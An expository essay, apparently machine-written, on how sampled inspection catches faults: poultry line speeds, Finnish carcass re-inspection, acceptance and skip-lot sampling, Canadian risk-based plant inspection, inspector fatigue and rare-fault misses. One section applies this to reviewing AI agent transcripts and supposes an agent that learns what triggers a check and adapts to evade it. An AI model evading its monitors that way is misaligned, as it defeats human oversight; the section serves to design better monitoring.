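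In 2005, FSIS used a year of records from twenty plants to build a model predicting how contamination would change if it moved inspectors off the line. In comments published by FSIS (2008), outside reviewers who had rerun the model reported that the number of online inspectors explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how much *Salmonella* prevalence changed between the samples before and after chilling. They thought this relationship was too weak for the agency to use the model to compare policies.

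The agency agreed that twenty plants might be too few, and expanded the data to 154. It also replied that inspector numbers might have no effect on *Salmonella*, in which case moving inspectors would do no harm. This is a reasonable argument for giving inspectors other work. But if *Salmonella* rates hardly change with the number of inspectors on the line, they can't be used to judge whether those inspectors are doing their job well.

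Bacterial counts partly reflect inspection quality, since the bacteria live in faeces and an inspector who misses a soiled bird lets them through. *Bio-Mapping Indicators and Pathogen Loads in a Commercial Broiler Processing Facility* describes a plant with a waiver to run at up to 175 birds a minute. After a series of antimicrobial treatments and chilling, its carcasses carried very few *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter*. The researchers take this as evidence that faster lines don't increase the risk of illness, but they varied the chemicals, not the speed. Their data show that a fast plant can produce chicken with low bacterial counts, but the same treatments would also hide a decline in inspection.

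Bacteria on the finished bird are the right thing to measure for preventing food poisoning. But the inspector also looks for diseased birds and visible contamination, which a *Salmonella* test doesn't detect.

Some recorded violations concern faults that inspectors can see, so they seem closer to what is needed, but the inspectors whose detection is in question also write the records. Suppose 100 birds have visible faeces on them, and the inspector spots 80 and records each one. The line then speeds up, the number of soiled birds rises to 125, and the inspector spots and records only 60 percent, or 75. Recorded violations fall by about 6 percent, while the number of soiled birds that get through rises from 20 to 50. A plant where inspection was getting worse could therefore produce the downward curve that Cox found.

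FSIS has a partial answer to this because inspectors also check ten-bird samples away from the line, where line speed doesn't limit how long they look. The agency reviews these results at plants with waivers. Publishing them separately from other violations, broken down by line speed, would provide much better evidence than the combined violation records. Cox's variables show only that inspectors recorded a violation of a particular rule in a given week, not how they found it.

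### The pilot plants and the agency's own prediction

The pilot project is the basis for FSIS's claim that one inspector can effectively check 175 birds a minute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the pilot data twice. In 2001 it objected that FSIS had no control group and that the plants had volunteered. Plants that volunteer for a pilot, like plants that qualify for a waiver, are probably better run than average. In 2013 the GAO found that FSIS's evaluation of the chicken plants used data from two short periods instead of the whole project.

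In the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), consumer groups and the food workers' union also use FSIS's own modelling of poultry to oppose its plan to remove the line-speed limit for pigs. They quote FSIS as saying that, without compensating measures, "increased nominal line speed is predicted to result in higher [Salmonella] prevalence". The coalition's footnote attributes the quotation to FSIS's (2012) reply to outside reviewers of a later version of its risk model.

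The prediction and Cox's result are compatible. The model predicted what would happen if speed rose and nothing else changed, while Cox studied plants with a compensating measure, because they had to show that their new equipment or procedures would maintain food safety. The disagreement is about which of these protections would remain if any plant could speed up without a waiver. Competent management, the chemical treatments and routine sampling probably would, but the entry test would not.

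FSIS's prediction deserves about as much weight as Cox's result, and neither deserves much. The prediction comes from a model, while Cox's result comes from plant data. Reviewers had mixed opinions of FSIS's models. In 2012, one reviewer accepted the general approach but found that the agency had carried uncertainty through the calculation incorrectly, which FSIS then fixed.

There is even less evidence for pork. The coalition points out that FSIS dropped its *Salmonella* standard for pig carcasses in 2019, so the agency lacks comparable data across plants. A study like Cox's would be hard to do, even though the proposal for pigs would remove the line-speed limit altogether.

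The coalition also argues that hurried workers puncture more intestines, which spreads faeces, and that inspectors have less time to notice it. It quotes one FSIS inspector who reported in 2018 that lines usually ran "so fast it is impossible to see anything on the carcass". One complaint can't establish how common the problem is, but it concerns what inspectors can see, which neither *Salmonella* tests nor violation counts measure. In *Comment Letters on the USDA Food Safety and Inspection Service's proposal*, Anderson (2026) opposed both of that year's rules mainly because of the danger to plant workers, but also raised food safety and environmental concerns.

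### What European inspectors can see

Gonzales, Roberts and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessment of low pathogenic avian influenza virus transmission via raw poultry meat* that EFSA's panel concluded that inspectors on fast lines are less likely to spot diseased tissue and faeces on the birds. The panel thought inspectors could, at best, examine a sample of the birds thoroughly.

This was expert judgement about a mechanism, not an estimate of how many more faults inspectors miss at a given speed. It is also an awkward source for opponents of faster lines, because EFSA did not propose slowing them. *Poultry meat inspection* explains that EFSA recommended removing visual inspection after slaughter and using other measures to replace some of the information on animal disease and welfare that inspectors would no longer collect. FSIS could cite the opinion in favour of moving its own inspectors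 off the line.

*Prerequisites of inspection conditions for uniform post-mortem inspection in broiler chicken slaughterhouses* (Törmä, Lundén and colleagues, 2021) examines what inspectors do in Finland. The researchers spent two days in each of four slaughterhouses, which together handle over 99 percent of the country's chickens. The inspectors are company employees who work under an official veterinarian. They stand at two stations, one after plucking and one after the organs come out.

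Each inspector had between 0.28 and 0.90 seconds per bird. In three of the four slaughterhouses, inspectors used part of that time to hang up dropped birds, cut off heads, pull out organs that the machine had left behind or remove feathers. The researchers counted these interruptions over 300 consecutive birds on each visit and subtracted the time they took.

| Finnish slaughterhouses | Time per bird |
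|---|---|
| Available to one inspector | 0.28 to 0.90 seconds |
| Available to all inspectors on the line together | 1.7 to 2.7 seconds |
| Left for inspection, all inspectors together | 1.4 to 1.7 seconds |

The slowest line had three inspectors and the fastest had six. At about 214 birds a minute, the six inspectors on the fastest line had a combined 1.7 seconds for each bird, nearly the same as one inspector has under the American Streamlined system. Six brief looks may find less than one long look, especially if all six inspectors miss the same kind of fault. But the slaughterhouses differed far less in the time left for inspection than in line speed, because the faster ones had more inspectors and one slaughterhouse lost almost half its inspection time to other tasks.

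More time per bird doesn't help if inspectors can't see the fault. In one slaughterhouse, inspectors could not properly examine the body cavity of any bird, and in the other three they did so only for a few birds that already looked suspicious. Lighting was often poor too. Only one slaughterhouse had 2,000 lux at both stations, roughly the level that the United States requires. In the fuller search formula, a hidden cavity or a dark station lowers the maximum chance of detection, while the side jobs reduce the time available for searching.

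In a second study (Törmä, Kaukonen and colleagues, 2024), one researcher re-examined 2,200 carcasses that inspectors at three slaughterhouses had passed in 2019. Depending on the slaughterhouse, 0.7 to 3.6 percent had faecal contamination and 0.4 to 2.0 percent still had pieces of gut attached. Another 0.2 to 0.5 percent showed signs of disease or other abnormal changes. On a line running at 9,000 birds an hour, the faecal contamination rates would mean 63 to 324 contaminated birds passing inspection every hour.

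Most of the faeces were inside the body cavity, where the inspectors could hardly look. The researcher repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, after checks of every cavity had become part of either official inspection or the company's own controls. Only one of the slaughterhouses had improved significantly. Requiring another check doesn't give people more time to do it, which may explain the poor result, though other obstacles may also have contributed.

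These are real escapes, so they are more useful here than *Salmonella* tests. They don't give the inspectors' sensitivity, because that also depends on how many soiled birds the inspectors had removed. Sensitivity was 50 percent if they had removed as many as they passed, and 80 percent if they had removed four times as many. The escapes also don't isolate the effect of speed, since the slaughterhouses differed in equipment, staffing and hygiene as well. The percentages don't apply to American plants, where the online inspector sees birds that sorters have already checked and washed.

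### Pieces per worker

The dispute over injuries to plant workers raised a similar difficulty, but there researchers measured the load on each person. For the 2025 Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation (PULSE), they surveyed and interviewed workers at plants with waivers and measured the physical demands of their jobs. According to FSIS's summary, 40 percent of workers reported work-related pain, but it was no more common at faster plants. Injury risk rose with the number of pieces each person handled per minute, which was similar at fast and slow plants. If a plant runs its line 25 percent faster and puts 25 percent more people on a job, each person's load stays the same.

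Line speed is a poor measure of how fast each person is working, because the faster plants have hired more people. A study that compares only line speeds may therefore find no effect even if a heavier workload does damage.

Something similar may explain Cox's flat trend line. Under the new system, the company's sorters find most of the problems, and plants consider how many trained sorters they have when they set their line speed. Sorters may give each bird more attention on a line at 175 with plenty of sorters than on a line at 130 with too few. Cox's variables don't include the number of sorters, so he couldn't compare plants by birds per sorter.

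Plants can spread the extra cutting and sorting over more workers, but a single online inspector takes the official final look at each bird, so an increase from 140 to 175 birds a minute adds 25 percent to that inspector's load. If higher speed harms detection anywhere in the plant, the harm should show up there first, but none of the American data measure detection at that point.

### An experiment on the line

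Measuring how line speed affects inspectors' accuracy would take a randomised version of the Finnish re-inspection. A plant would run at 120, 140 and 175 birds a minute in random order, changing speed every hour or so within the same flock, so that better plants choosing higher speeds couldn't skew the results. Someone would pull birds at random from those the online inspector had just passed, and a veterinarian who didn't know the line speed would examine each one inside and out with no time limit. The veterinarian would also examine the birds the inspector had rejected, to find out how many were really faulty.

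The two counts together give the sensitivity. Suppose an inspector checks 8,400 birds in an hour and correctly rejects 40. If 0.5 percent of the sampled birds that the inspector accepted are faulty, about 42 faulty birds got through that hour, so the inspector caught 40 out of 82, or 49 percent. Comparing that percentage across line speeds would show directly whether inspectors miss a larger share of faulty birds when they have less time.

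Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 1 percent of passed birds were faulty at 140 a minute and 1.5 percent at 175, the veterinarian would have to examine roughly 7,700 birds at each speed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At half a minute per bird, that would take about 64 hours for each speed. The trial would need more birds than this because faults tend to cluster within flocks.

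The trial should also vary staffing. Running the line at 175 birds per minute with one online inspector on some days and two on others, who take alternate birds, would separate the effect of line speed from the effect of each inspector's workload. Varying the number of sorters in the same way would show how much the result depends on them. FSIS already has a legal route for this because its waiver regulation allows waivers "to permit experimentation". In 2023, 49 chicken plants held line-speed waivers.

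## Checking a sample when there is too much to check

Unlike American poultry inspectors, most reviewers have no legal duty to look at every item. When there are too many items to check, they check some properly and let the rest through. Poultry inspectors also sample for part of the day, in the ten-bird checks they do away from the moving chain.

Reviewers who sample may want to know how common faults are, or they may want to stop the faulty items. The precision of an estimate depends on how many items they check. With n items checked and a prevalence of p, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

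± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The total number of items isn't in this formula and hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. But the share of faults that reviewers stop is the sampling rate times the sensitivity, and the sampling rate falls as the total grows.

Suppose 10,000 items arrive each day, 1 percent of them are faulty, and reviewers check 500 and catch every fault in them. They can estimate the fault rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, and they stop about 5 of the 100 faults. If volume grows to 100,000 items and they still check 500, their estimate is just as accurate, and the daily quality report would look the same. But they still stop only about 5 faults, now out of 1,000, so the share they stop falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

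### What ten birds can show

If a share p of items is faulty, one randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the examiner recognises only a share s of the faults, p becomes p × s. The table applies this to ten-bird checks, using the lowest and highest rates of faecal contamination that Törmä and colleagues found on passed birds in Finland. Eight checks would be one an hour over an eight-hour shift.

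| Birds contaminated | Contaminated birds the examiner recognises | Chance of a find in one check | Chance in eight checks | Birds needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | all | 7% | 43% | about 430 |
| 0.7% | half | 3% | 24% | about 860 |
| 3.6% | all | 31% | 95% | about 83 |
| 3.6% | half | 17% | 77% | about 170 |

In the last column, n is the sample size that gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. The chance of finding none, (1 − p)^n, must then be 0.05, which for small p means n is about 3/p, or 3/(p × s) if the examiner catches only a share s of faults. Conversely, if all n items checked are sound, the fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

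A line running at 140 birds a minute handles 67,200 in eight hours. At the lower rate, about 470 of those are contaminated, and the eight checks will contain one of them about half the time. Removing that bird makes no real difference to consumers, so the check is useful only if a bad result leads the plant to correct something. FSIS expects a plant's process control procedures to include planned responses to bad results.

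### Judging a batch by its sample

Factories often use acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than a set number of items are faulty. Otherwise the inspector rejects the batch or has every item checked. The poultry test follows the same principle, since a plant must rework its birds when the defect points exceed a limit.

Suppose the inspector draws 80 items and tolerates one fault. The chance of accepting the batch is the chance of no faults plus the chance of exactly one:

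(1 − p)^80 + 80 × p × (1 − p)^79

A batch with 0.5 percent faulty items passes 94 percent of the time, one with 2 percent passes 52 percent of the time, and one with 5 percent passes 9 percent of the time. Checking a sample can therefore stop far more faulty items than the sample contains. In a batch of 5,000 with 5 percent faulty, the 80 sampled items include about four of the 250 faulty ones, but nine times in ten the inspector rejects the whole batch. A batch of the same size with 0.5 percent faulty has 25 faulty items, which this plan will usually let through.

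The formula assumes that the items in the sample are independent, but faults often come in runs, for example when an evisceration machine slips out of adjustment. If one bird in a hundred is contaminated, always in runs of 100, then ten birds taken at random times have about a 10 percent chance of including a contaminated one. Ten neighbouring birds have only about a 1 percent chance, little more than a single bird, because they nearly always come from entirely inside a run or entirely outside one.

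Skip-lot schemes save further effort by relaxing the checks on producers with good records. For example, after accepting ten batches in a row, the inspector checks only one batch in five, chosen at random, and returns to checking every batch after a rejection. Under the plan above, even a producer with 0.5 percent faulty items gets ten batches in a row accepted on only about half of all attempts, and a producer with 2 percent does so on about one in 650.

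The weakness is that a producer can get worse after qualifying. Let f be the share of batches that the inspector checks, and a the chance that a check rejects a bad batch. If every batch suddenly turns bad, the average number that go out before the first rejection is

(1 − f × a) / (f × a)

Suppose every batch starts coming out bad, and an inspector recognizes 90 percent of the bad batches she checks. On average, 0.1 bad batches get through before she catches one if she checks every batch, and 4.6 get through if she checks one in five at random. Checking only a sample is safe only if quality changes slowly, or if something other than the sample gives warning when it changes.

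Some regulators now treat whole plants in a similar way. RRI Canada's *Risk Scoring Rules for Meat Inspection* describes a 2026 regulation in Nova Scotia that has an administrator score each licensed meat plant. The regulation also gives plant staff a larger part in inspection and allows more flexible inspection arrangements.

### Looking where the risk seems highest

Reviewers can also concentrate on the items most likely to be faulty. Suppose 10,000 items a day contain 100 faults and there is time to check 1,000. Checking a random sample finds about ten faults. If 60 of the faults are among the 1,000 items with the highest risk scores, checking those items finds 60. Reviewers miss the other 40 every day and don't find out, because they never check the low-scoring items.

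If reviewers spent 100 of the 1,000 checks on a random sample of low-scoring items, they would catch about six fewer faults a day. But in a month they would also find about 13 faults that the score had missed, enough to show that the score needs improving.

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) uses a score of this kind to decide which food plants to visit. According to CFIA's *Audit of Establishment-based Risk Assessment Model* (2025), the model starts from the years of healthy life that Canadians lose to 18 food-borne pathogens. It divides those years among types of food and then among plants, according to what each plant makes and how much. It then adjusts each plant's result for the plant's precautions and record of following the rules, and puts the plant in one of seven risk categories.

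A risk score can miss a fault, as happened at Joriki's plant in Pickering, Ontario. The plant made plant-based drinks, and in 2024 some of them were contaminated with *Listeria* bacteria. Public Health Ontario's *Investigation Highlights How a 2024 Listeria Outbreak In Canada Was Linked to...* (2026) reports 20 confirmed cases and three deaths. According to CFIA's *Statement on the conclusion of the food safety investigation* (2024), a 2021 risk assessment had not classed the plant as high-risk, so the agency had never done a licence inspection there. Its staff had visited only to follow up consumer complaints about problems such as mould and possible allergens. After the outbreak, investigators found that the plant was not properly swabbing its premises or testing its finished products. An earlier inspection might well have revealed this.

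No one had linked plant-based drinks to illness in Canada before, and a score based largely on past illness tends to rate a new kind of danger as low. CFIA had also sampled plant-based milk alternatives for three years and found no *Listeria*. But even 300 samples could all come back clean when 1 percent of cartons are contaminated, and samples from other factories are almost no guide to conditions in one badly run plant.

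The score also depended on poor data. When a plant had not filled in the agency's questionnaire, the model gave it an average risk for its type of food. CFIA's auditors found that about three-quarters of complaint and recall files never reached the model, because the databases had no common field linking them to a plant. In a test on a fictional dairy, omitting a zero from the production volume moved the dairy to a lower risk category. Among plants with no questionnaire at the start of the year, 21 percent of those that inspectors visited later completed one, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Plants that nobody visits therefore tend to keep their average score, which gives inspectors little reason to visit them.

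The auditors still judged the model's governance effective, and the agency has fixed some of these problems. It has made the questionnaire compulsory for a licence, and in early 2025 staff added plant identifiers to five years of recall files. It is harder to tell whether the model's scores are right. On its page about the model, CFIA reports mostly good agreement with senior inspectors, who sorted plants by risk using a summary of the same information. This shows that the model reproduces expert judgement, but not that the model or the experts can identify the next plant like Joriki.

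### Canada ends daily visits to many meat plants

On 1 October 2026 the agency began to rely on risk-based visits in plants where inspectors had gone every day. Under the older practice, according to a statement in the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, an inspector was present whenever a slaughter plant was running and visited meat-processing plants once every shift. The Canadian Press' *Changes to inspection rules at food plants putting safety at risk* (2026) reports that daily inspections have ended in meat plants that sell only within Canada or export only to countries other than the United States. Plants that supply the United States still have daily inspections because of American trade requirements.

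CFIA calls the change a "reallocation" and "not a reduction". It promises a greater presence at plants with riskier activities or poor results. It also says that about $30 million in redirected money will pay for around 250 new inspection and oversight positions. The inspectors' union objects that the agency has replaced a clear standard with "a black box", and that no one has told the public how often an inspector will now visit a domestic plant.

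That number matters a great deal for short-lived faults. If a plant's cleaning lapses for five working days, an inspector who visits daily will be there on all five, while one who visits every 20 working days has a one-in-four chance of being there during the lapse. Frequency matters less for lasting faults, such as Joriki's inadequate testing, and one long review of the records may find problems that 20 short visits would miss.

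There is a reasonable case for moving inspectors. Under the old arrangement, some of them visited the same meat plants every shift while Joriki received no licence inspections. After the outbreak, the agency set out to inspect more than 2,400 food manufacturers by autumn 2026, and Quality Assurance Magazine reports that most of the effort was to go to licensed plants that had never been inspected. If the time saved on daily visits goes to plants like these, fewer problems could escape detection overall.

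Whether it will go there is uncertain. The agency's total workforce shrank from 6,833 in 2024 to 6,207 in March 2026, according to The Canadian Press, and CFIA's *Transition Materials for President* (2026) sets out $154.6 million in spending cuts over three years. It is too early to have evidence on the results. The plants that still have daily visits could serve as a comparison group, though these exporters to the United States probably differ from the other plants in size and equipment.

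### Reading the logs of AI agents

AI agents leave a transcript of each task, with the commands they ran and the files they changed. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day, one in 10,000 contains a harmful action, and reviewers read 300 a day, chosen at random. The agents then produce about 100 harmful transcripts a day, and the reviewers have a 3 percent daily chance of reading at least one. On average, they will take 33 days to read their first harmful transcript, and they need 100 days for a 95 percent chance of having read one. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, both periods double.

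Assuming they recognise every one, about 3,300 harmful transcripts will have gone by when they find the first. In general, this number is

1 / (sampling rate × sensitivity)

and it doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. If use of the agents grows tenfold and the reviewers still read 300 transcripts, the first discovery takes just as long, but the agents will have produced about 33,000 harmful transcripts by then. A day without a find is no comfort either. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean transcripts are compatible with a rate of 1 percent, or 10,000 harmful transcripts a day.

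The reviewers' chance of reading a harmful action depends on whether the one in 10,000 refers to transcripts or to single actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and each transcript contains 50 actions, about one transcript in 200 is affected. The reviewers then have a 78 percent chance each day of reading at least one harmful action, but they have to spot one or two among the 15,000 actions they read.

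AI agents' failures probably cluster, since copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose all 100 harmful transcripts come from one customer's badly configured system, which produces 2,000 transcripts a day. A random sample is no more likely to include one than if they were spread across customers. But once reviewers find one, reading another 60 transcripts from that customer should turn up about three more, which they would probably miss if they treated the first as an isolated error.

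A monitor that chooses which transcripts people read can raise the odds of finding a problem, but it has the same weakness as any other risk score. A plant manager can also adapt to a score or a schedule, and so might an agent that has some idea of what triggers a check. Choosing transcripts at random after the work is finished gives some protection, because the agent can't tell from the task which ones people will read.

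A good record also goes out of date faster for AI agents than for a slaughterhouse. A company can replace the model behind all its agents overnight, and the old model's clean transcripts are weak evidence about the new one. A skip-lot scheme for agents would need to return to full checking with every new version, and probably whenever customers started using the agents for a different kind of work.

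### One event that nobody can undo

Acceptance sampling suits products for which a few faults are tolerable, such as oranges, because a shop can refund the price of a bad one. A refund cannot repair the damage if an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records. Yet in the example above, that deletion would raise the day's count of harmful transcripts only from 100 to 101 in a million, and the measured quality would still round to 99.99 percent.

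Suppose the company's agents complete N tasks a year, and it wants the chance of such an event to stay below 1 percent a year. The event must then occur less than once in 100 × N tasks. By the 3/p rule, showing this from transcripts alone would require 300 × N clean ones, which the agents would take 300 years to produce at the current volume. Even if reviewers read every transcript for a full year, recognised every fault and found no such event, the true rate could still be as high as three a year.

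Sampling finished work also comes too late when the work can't be undone. A poultry plant can hold back its birds after a bad ten-bird check because they haven't left the building. But CFIA issued its recall of the plant-based drinks 18 days after its investigation began, when people had already died. Every action that an AI agent can't reverse has to be checked before it happens. Sorting actions by how much damage they could do shows which ones need this check, whereas a score based on how often they go wrong would put the rarest disasters last.

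## Long shifts and rare faults

A reviewer's sensitivity depends not just on the time per item, as in the formulas so far, but also on how long the reviewer has been working and how often faults turn up. *21st Century Meat Inspector* (Watson, Rady and colleagues, 2021) describes a British poultry plant that slaughters 250,000 birds a day on two lines, with two full-time inspectors on each. If the four inspectors split the birds evenly, each judges about 62,500 a day, nearly all of them sound.

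### Watching for two hours

Psychologists call the fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it for the British air force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they began missing targets. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), his volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 moves, the pointer jumped two steps and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

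The decline tends to be worse when observers have more items to judge per minute, faulty or not (a higher event rate). In *Vigilance*, Jerison and Pickett (1964) raised the event rate from 5 to 30 a minute without changing the number of signals, and observers detected far fewer of them. One likely reason is that observers can rest between events without missing any when the rate is low, but any lapse at a high rate covers at least one event. On a slaughter line, nearly six birds pass during a two-second lapse at 175 a minute, compared with about one at 35.

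Experiments that add events without adding signals also make the signals rarer, and rarity itself lowers detection. A faster slaughter line brings more faulty birds along with the sound ones, so these experiments probably overstate how much extra speed lowers detection there.

Chicken inspectors seem to decline more slowly than Mackworth's volunteers. Pasternak and colleagues cite Drury and Sinclair (1983), who found that inspectors warm up and then get gradually worse over two hours. Pasternak and colleagues contrast this with the textbook advice to limit an inspection task to 30 minutes. They don't say how large the decline is, so it can't be compared with the effect of line speed. In their own experiment with oranges, they ran no tests in the first or last two hours of the working day because inspectors' efficiency differs significantly then, so their detection rates describe the middle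 of a shift.

The decline is probably milder at work than in the laboratory. Mackworth's task was extremely dull, the signal was brief and faint, and missing it had no consequences. An experienced inspector handles real objects, knows what the faults look like and has a job to lose. Still, in a survey reported in *Job demands and worker health in machine-paced poultry inspection* (1981), full-time line inspectors generally had higher job stress than colleagues who spent less time on the line, though the survey didn't measure how many faults either group found.

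### Later in the working day

The best field evidence on tiredness comes from restaurant inspections. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. The 86 inspectors worked alone and usually made one to three visits a day.

The researchers compared visits by the same inspector to the same business on days when the visit came earlier or later in the inspector's schedule. This removes the effect of lasting differences in how strict inspectors are and how clean kitchens are. The researchers also adjusted for the time of day, the type of inspection and the number of previous inspections at the business. Because inspectors need evidence to cite a violation, the researchers assumed that a lower count meant inspectors had missed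 violations or not recorded them.

Inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations for each inspection they had already completed that day. An inspector on a fourth visit would cite about 9 percent fewer than if the same visit had come first. The average inspection produced 2.4 citations, so moving visits from first to second in the day would lose about one citation per 13 visits.

However, inspections also got shorter as inspectors worked more hours. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures hours already spent inspecting instead of visits. Each additional hour reduced citations in the next inspection by 3.73 percent and shortened it by 3.1 percent. Citations per hour on site also fell by about 1.9 percent, so shorter visits explain only part of the drop.

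Inspectors also cited about 5 percent fewer violations when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. Those visits were 4.3 percent shorter, while citations per hour hardly changed, which suggests that inspectors were hurrying to get home. The drop was detectable only among less serious violations.

Businesses that had more violations at their previous inspection were, if anything, visited very slightly later in the day, so the records don't support the idea that inspectors saved the easy visits for last.

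A harder objection is that restaurants clean up when they know an inspector is near. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) studied Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls, where an inspector often checks several restaurants in one visit. The same restaurant received 21 percent more penalty points when the inspector came to it first than when it had time to prepare. The difference was mostly in faults that staff could fix quickly, such as unwashed hands, and was close to zero for faults such as bad plumbing. Tiredness can't explain the difference, because it persisted when Makofske kept only the later inspections that began in the first hour of the inspector's shift.

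Forewarning could explain part of what Ibanez and Toffel found. Their inspectors grouped visits by location to save travel. If just under one in five second visits were in the same building as the first, an effect as large as the one in Las Vegas would alone produce a 3 percent drop. Counting quick fixes and lasting faults separately would help to distinguish forewarning from fatigue, because forewarning should mainly reduce faults that staff can fix quickly, such as unwashed hands, while a tired inspector should also overlook lasting ones, such as broken sinks.

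The psychological explanation is also less secure than it was. Ibanez and Toffel drew partly on the theory that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, and on a study in which judges refused parole more often as they worked through the day's cases. Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested the theory in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Inspectors may still get tired, but the size of the effect has to be estimated from field data like these. A few percent per visit is small compared with the orange inspectors' losses when their time per fruit was halved.

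### Radiologists' errors by hour and by volume

Radiologists work longer shifts and see many more cases. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, examined a company that reads scans remotely for hospitals. A second review found 4,294 major errors in 2.9 million examinations, or 0.15 percent. The errors came nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

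The difference in volume looks like strong evidence that busy radiologists are less accurate, but it isn't. A shift with 120 examinations has twice as many chances of an error as a shift with 60, even if the radiologist is equally careful in both. If every examination carries the same small risk, the average volume of the shifts with errors should be

m + s² / m

where m is the average volume of all shifts and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much volume varies. Here m is 67.6 and s is 60.2, which gives about 121. The observed figure of 119 is almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce.

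The timing is more persuasive. With a steady pace and a constant error rate, errors on a 12-hour shift would come six hours in on average. Nine hours suggests that accuracy declined, unless the radiologists also read more examinations late in their shifts. Comparing errors per report in each period would account for that, and *Fatigue in radiology* describes a small study that did so. Ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours made major errors in 2 percent of reports during the last two hours and in 1 percent earlier in the shift.

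Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the problem with volume by dividing errors by the number of scans read. At one American hospital, specialists in brain and spine imaging made 1.34 recorded errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts with more than 28. The rate reached 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 scans, about 2.3 times the lowest rate. It fell to 2.07 on the busiest shifts, but there were few of those.

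The researchers chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also did not adjust for the length of the shift or the difficulty of the scans. If busy shifts contained more simple scans, as they suspect, the true effect of volume would be larger than it appears. Counting scans also doesn't separate the effects of tiredness from those of haste, because a radiologist with nine hours has 28 minutes for each of 19 scans but only eight minutes for each of 67.

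The effect of night work on accuracy may depend on the schedule. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites a study that found major errors in 0.13 percent of ordinary X-ray, ultrasound and CT examinations by day and 0.14 percent overnight. For MRI and scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15 percent by day and 0.23 percent overnight. At the hospital in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected junior radiologists' reports no more often at night than by day. The juniors wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital gave them 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Either the lighter load or the rest could explain why corrections were no more frequent at night.

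### When almost nothing is wrong

Reviewers also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

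Signal detection theory, first developed for radar, explains part of this. It separates how well a reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones from how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting anything. Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is, on a numerical scale. Sound items average 0 and faulty ones average D, but both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects every item that scores above a threshold k. Then

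sensitivity = Φ(D − k)

false alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, without any change in the reviewer's eyesight or skill.

A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should reject an item when it is more likely to be faulty than sound. That depends on the prevalence, p, as well as on the item's score. Working through the bell curves gives the best threshold:

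k = D/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / D

The table uses D = 3, which makes the misses at 50 percent prevalence match those in the experiment.

| Prevalence | Best threshold | Faults missed at that threshold | Sound items rejected | Tools missed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 6.7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% | 30% |

A sensible reviewer would therefore miss more rare faults if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. Out of 10,000 items with 100 faulty ones, a reviewer who keeps the threshold at 1.5 misses only 7 faults but wrongly rejects about 660 sound items. A reviewer with a threshold of 3.0 misses 51 faults and wrongly rejects 12 sound items. The second reviewer makes about a tenth as many errors and would score much better if all errors counted equally. A reviewer who approved everything would make 100 errors and would also score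 better than the first.

If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is lower by ln(R)/D. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a miss has to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm to bring the threshold back to 1.5.

Thresholds vary between people as well. In *Factors affecting presence of feed in crops of broilers at slaughter* (Eriksson, 2022), two shifts of inspectors at a Swedish chicken slaughterhouse recorded significantly different shares of birds with a full crop, the pouch where a chicken stores food. The farmers' routines didn't explain how many full crops the inspectors recorded. The two shifts may have received different birds, but they may also have disagreed about what counts as full.

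The other part of the explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Wolfe's observers answered "nothing there" more quickly when tools were rare. The search formula depends on how long a reviewer actually looks, which can be short even when a manager allows plenty of time for each item.

Recent experience seems to shift people's standards too. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited 1.5 percent more violations at a business for each extra violation at the previous one. Part of the decline Mackworth observed may have a similar cause, if his volunteers at first expected more jumps than they got and gradually became less willing to report one.

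### Disputed results, and the oranges again

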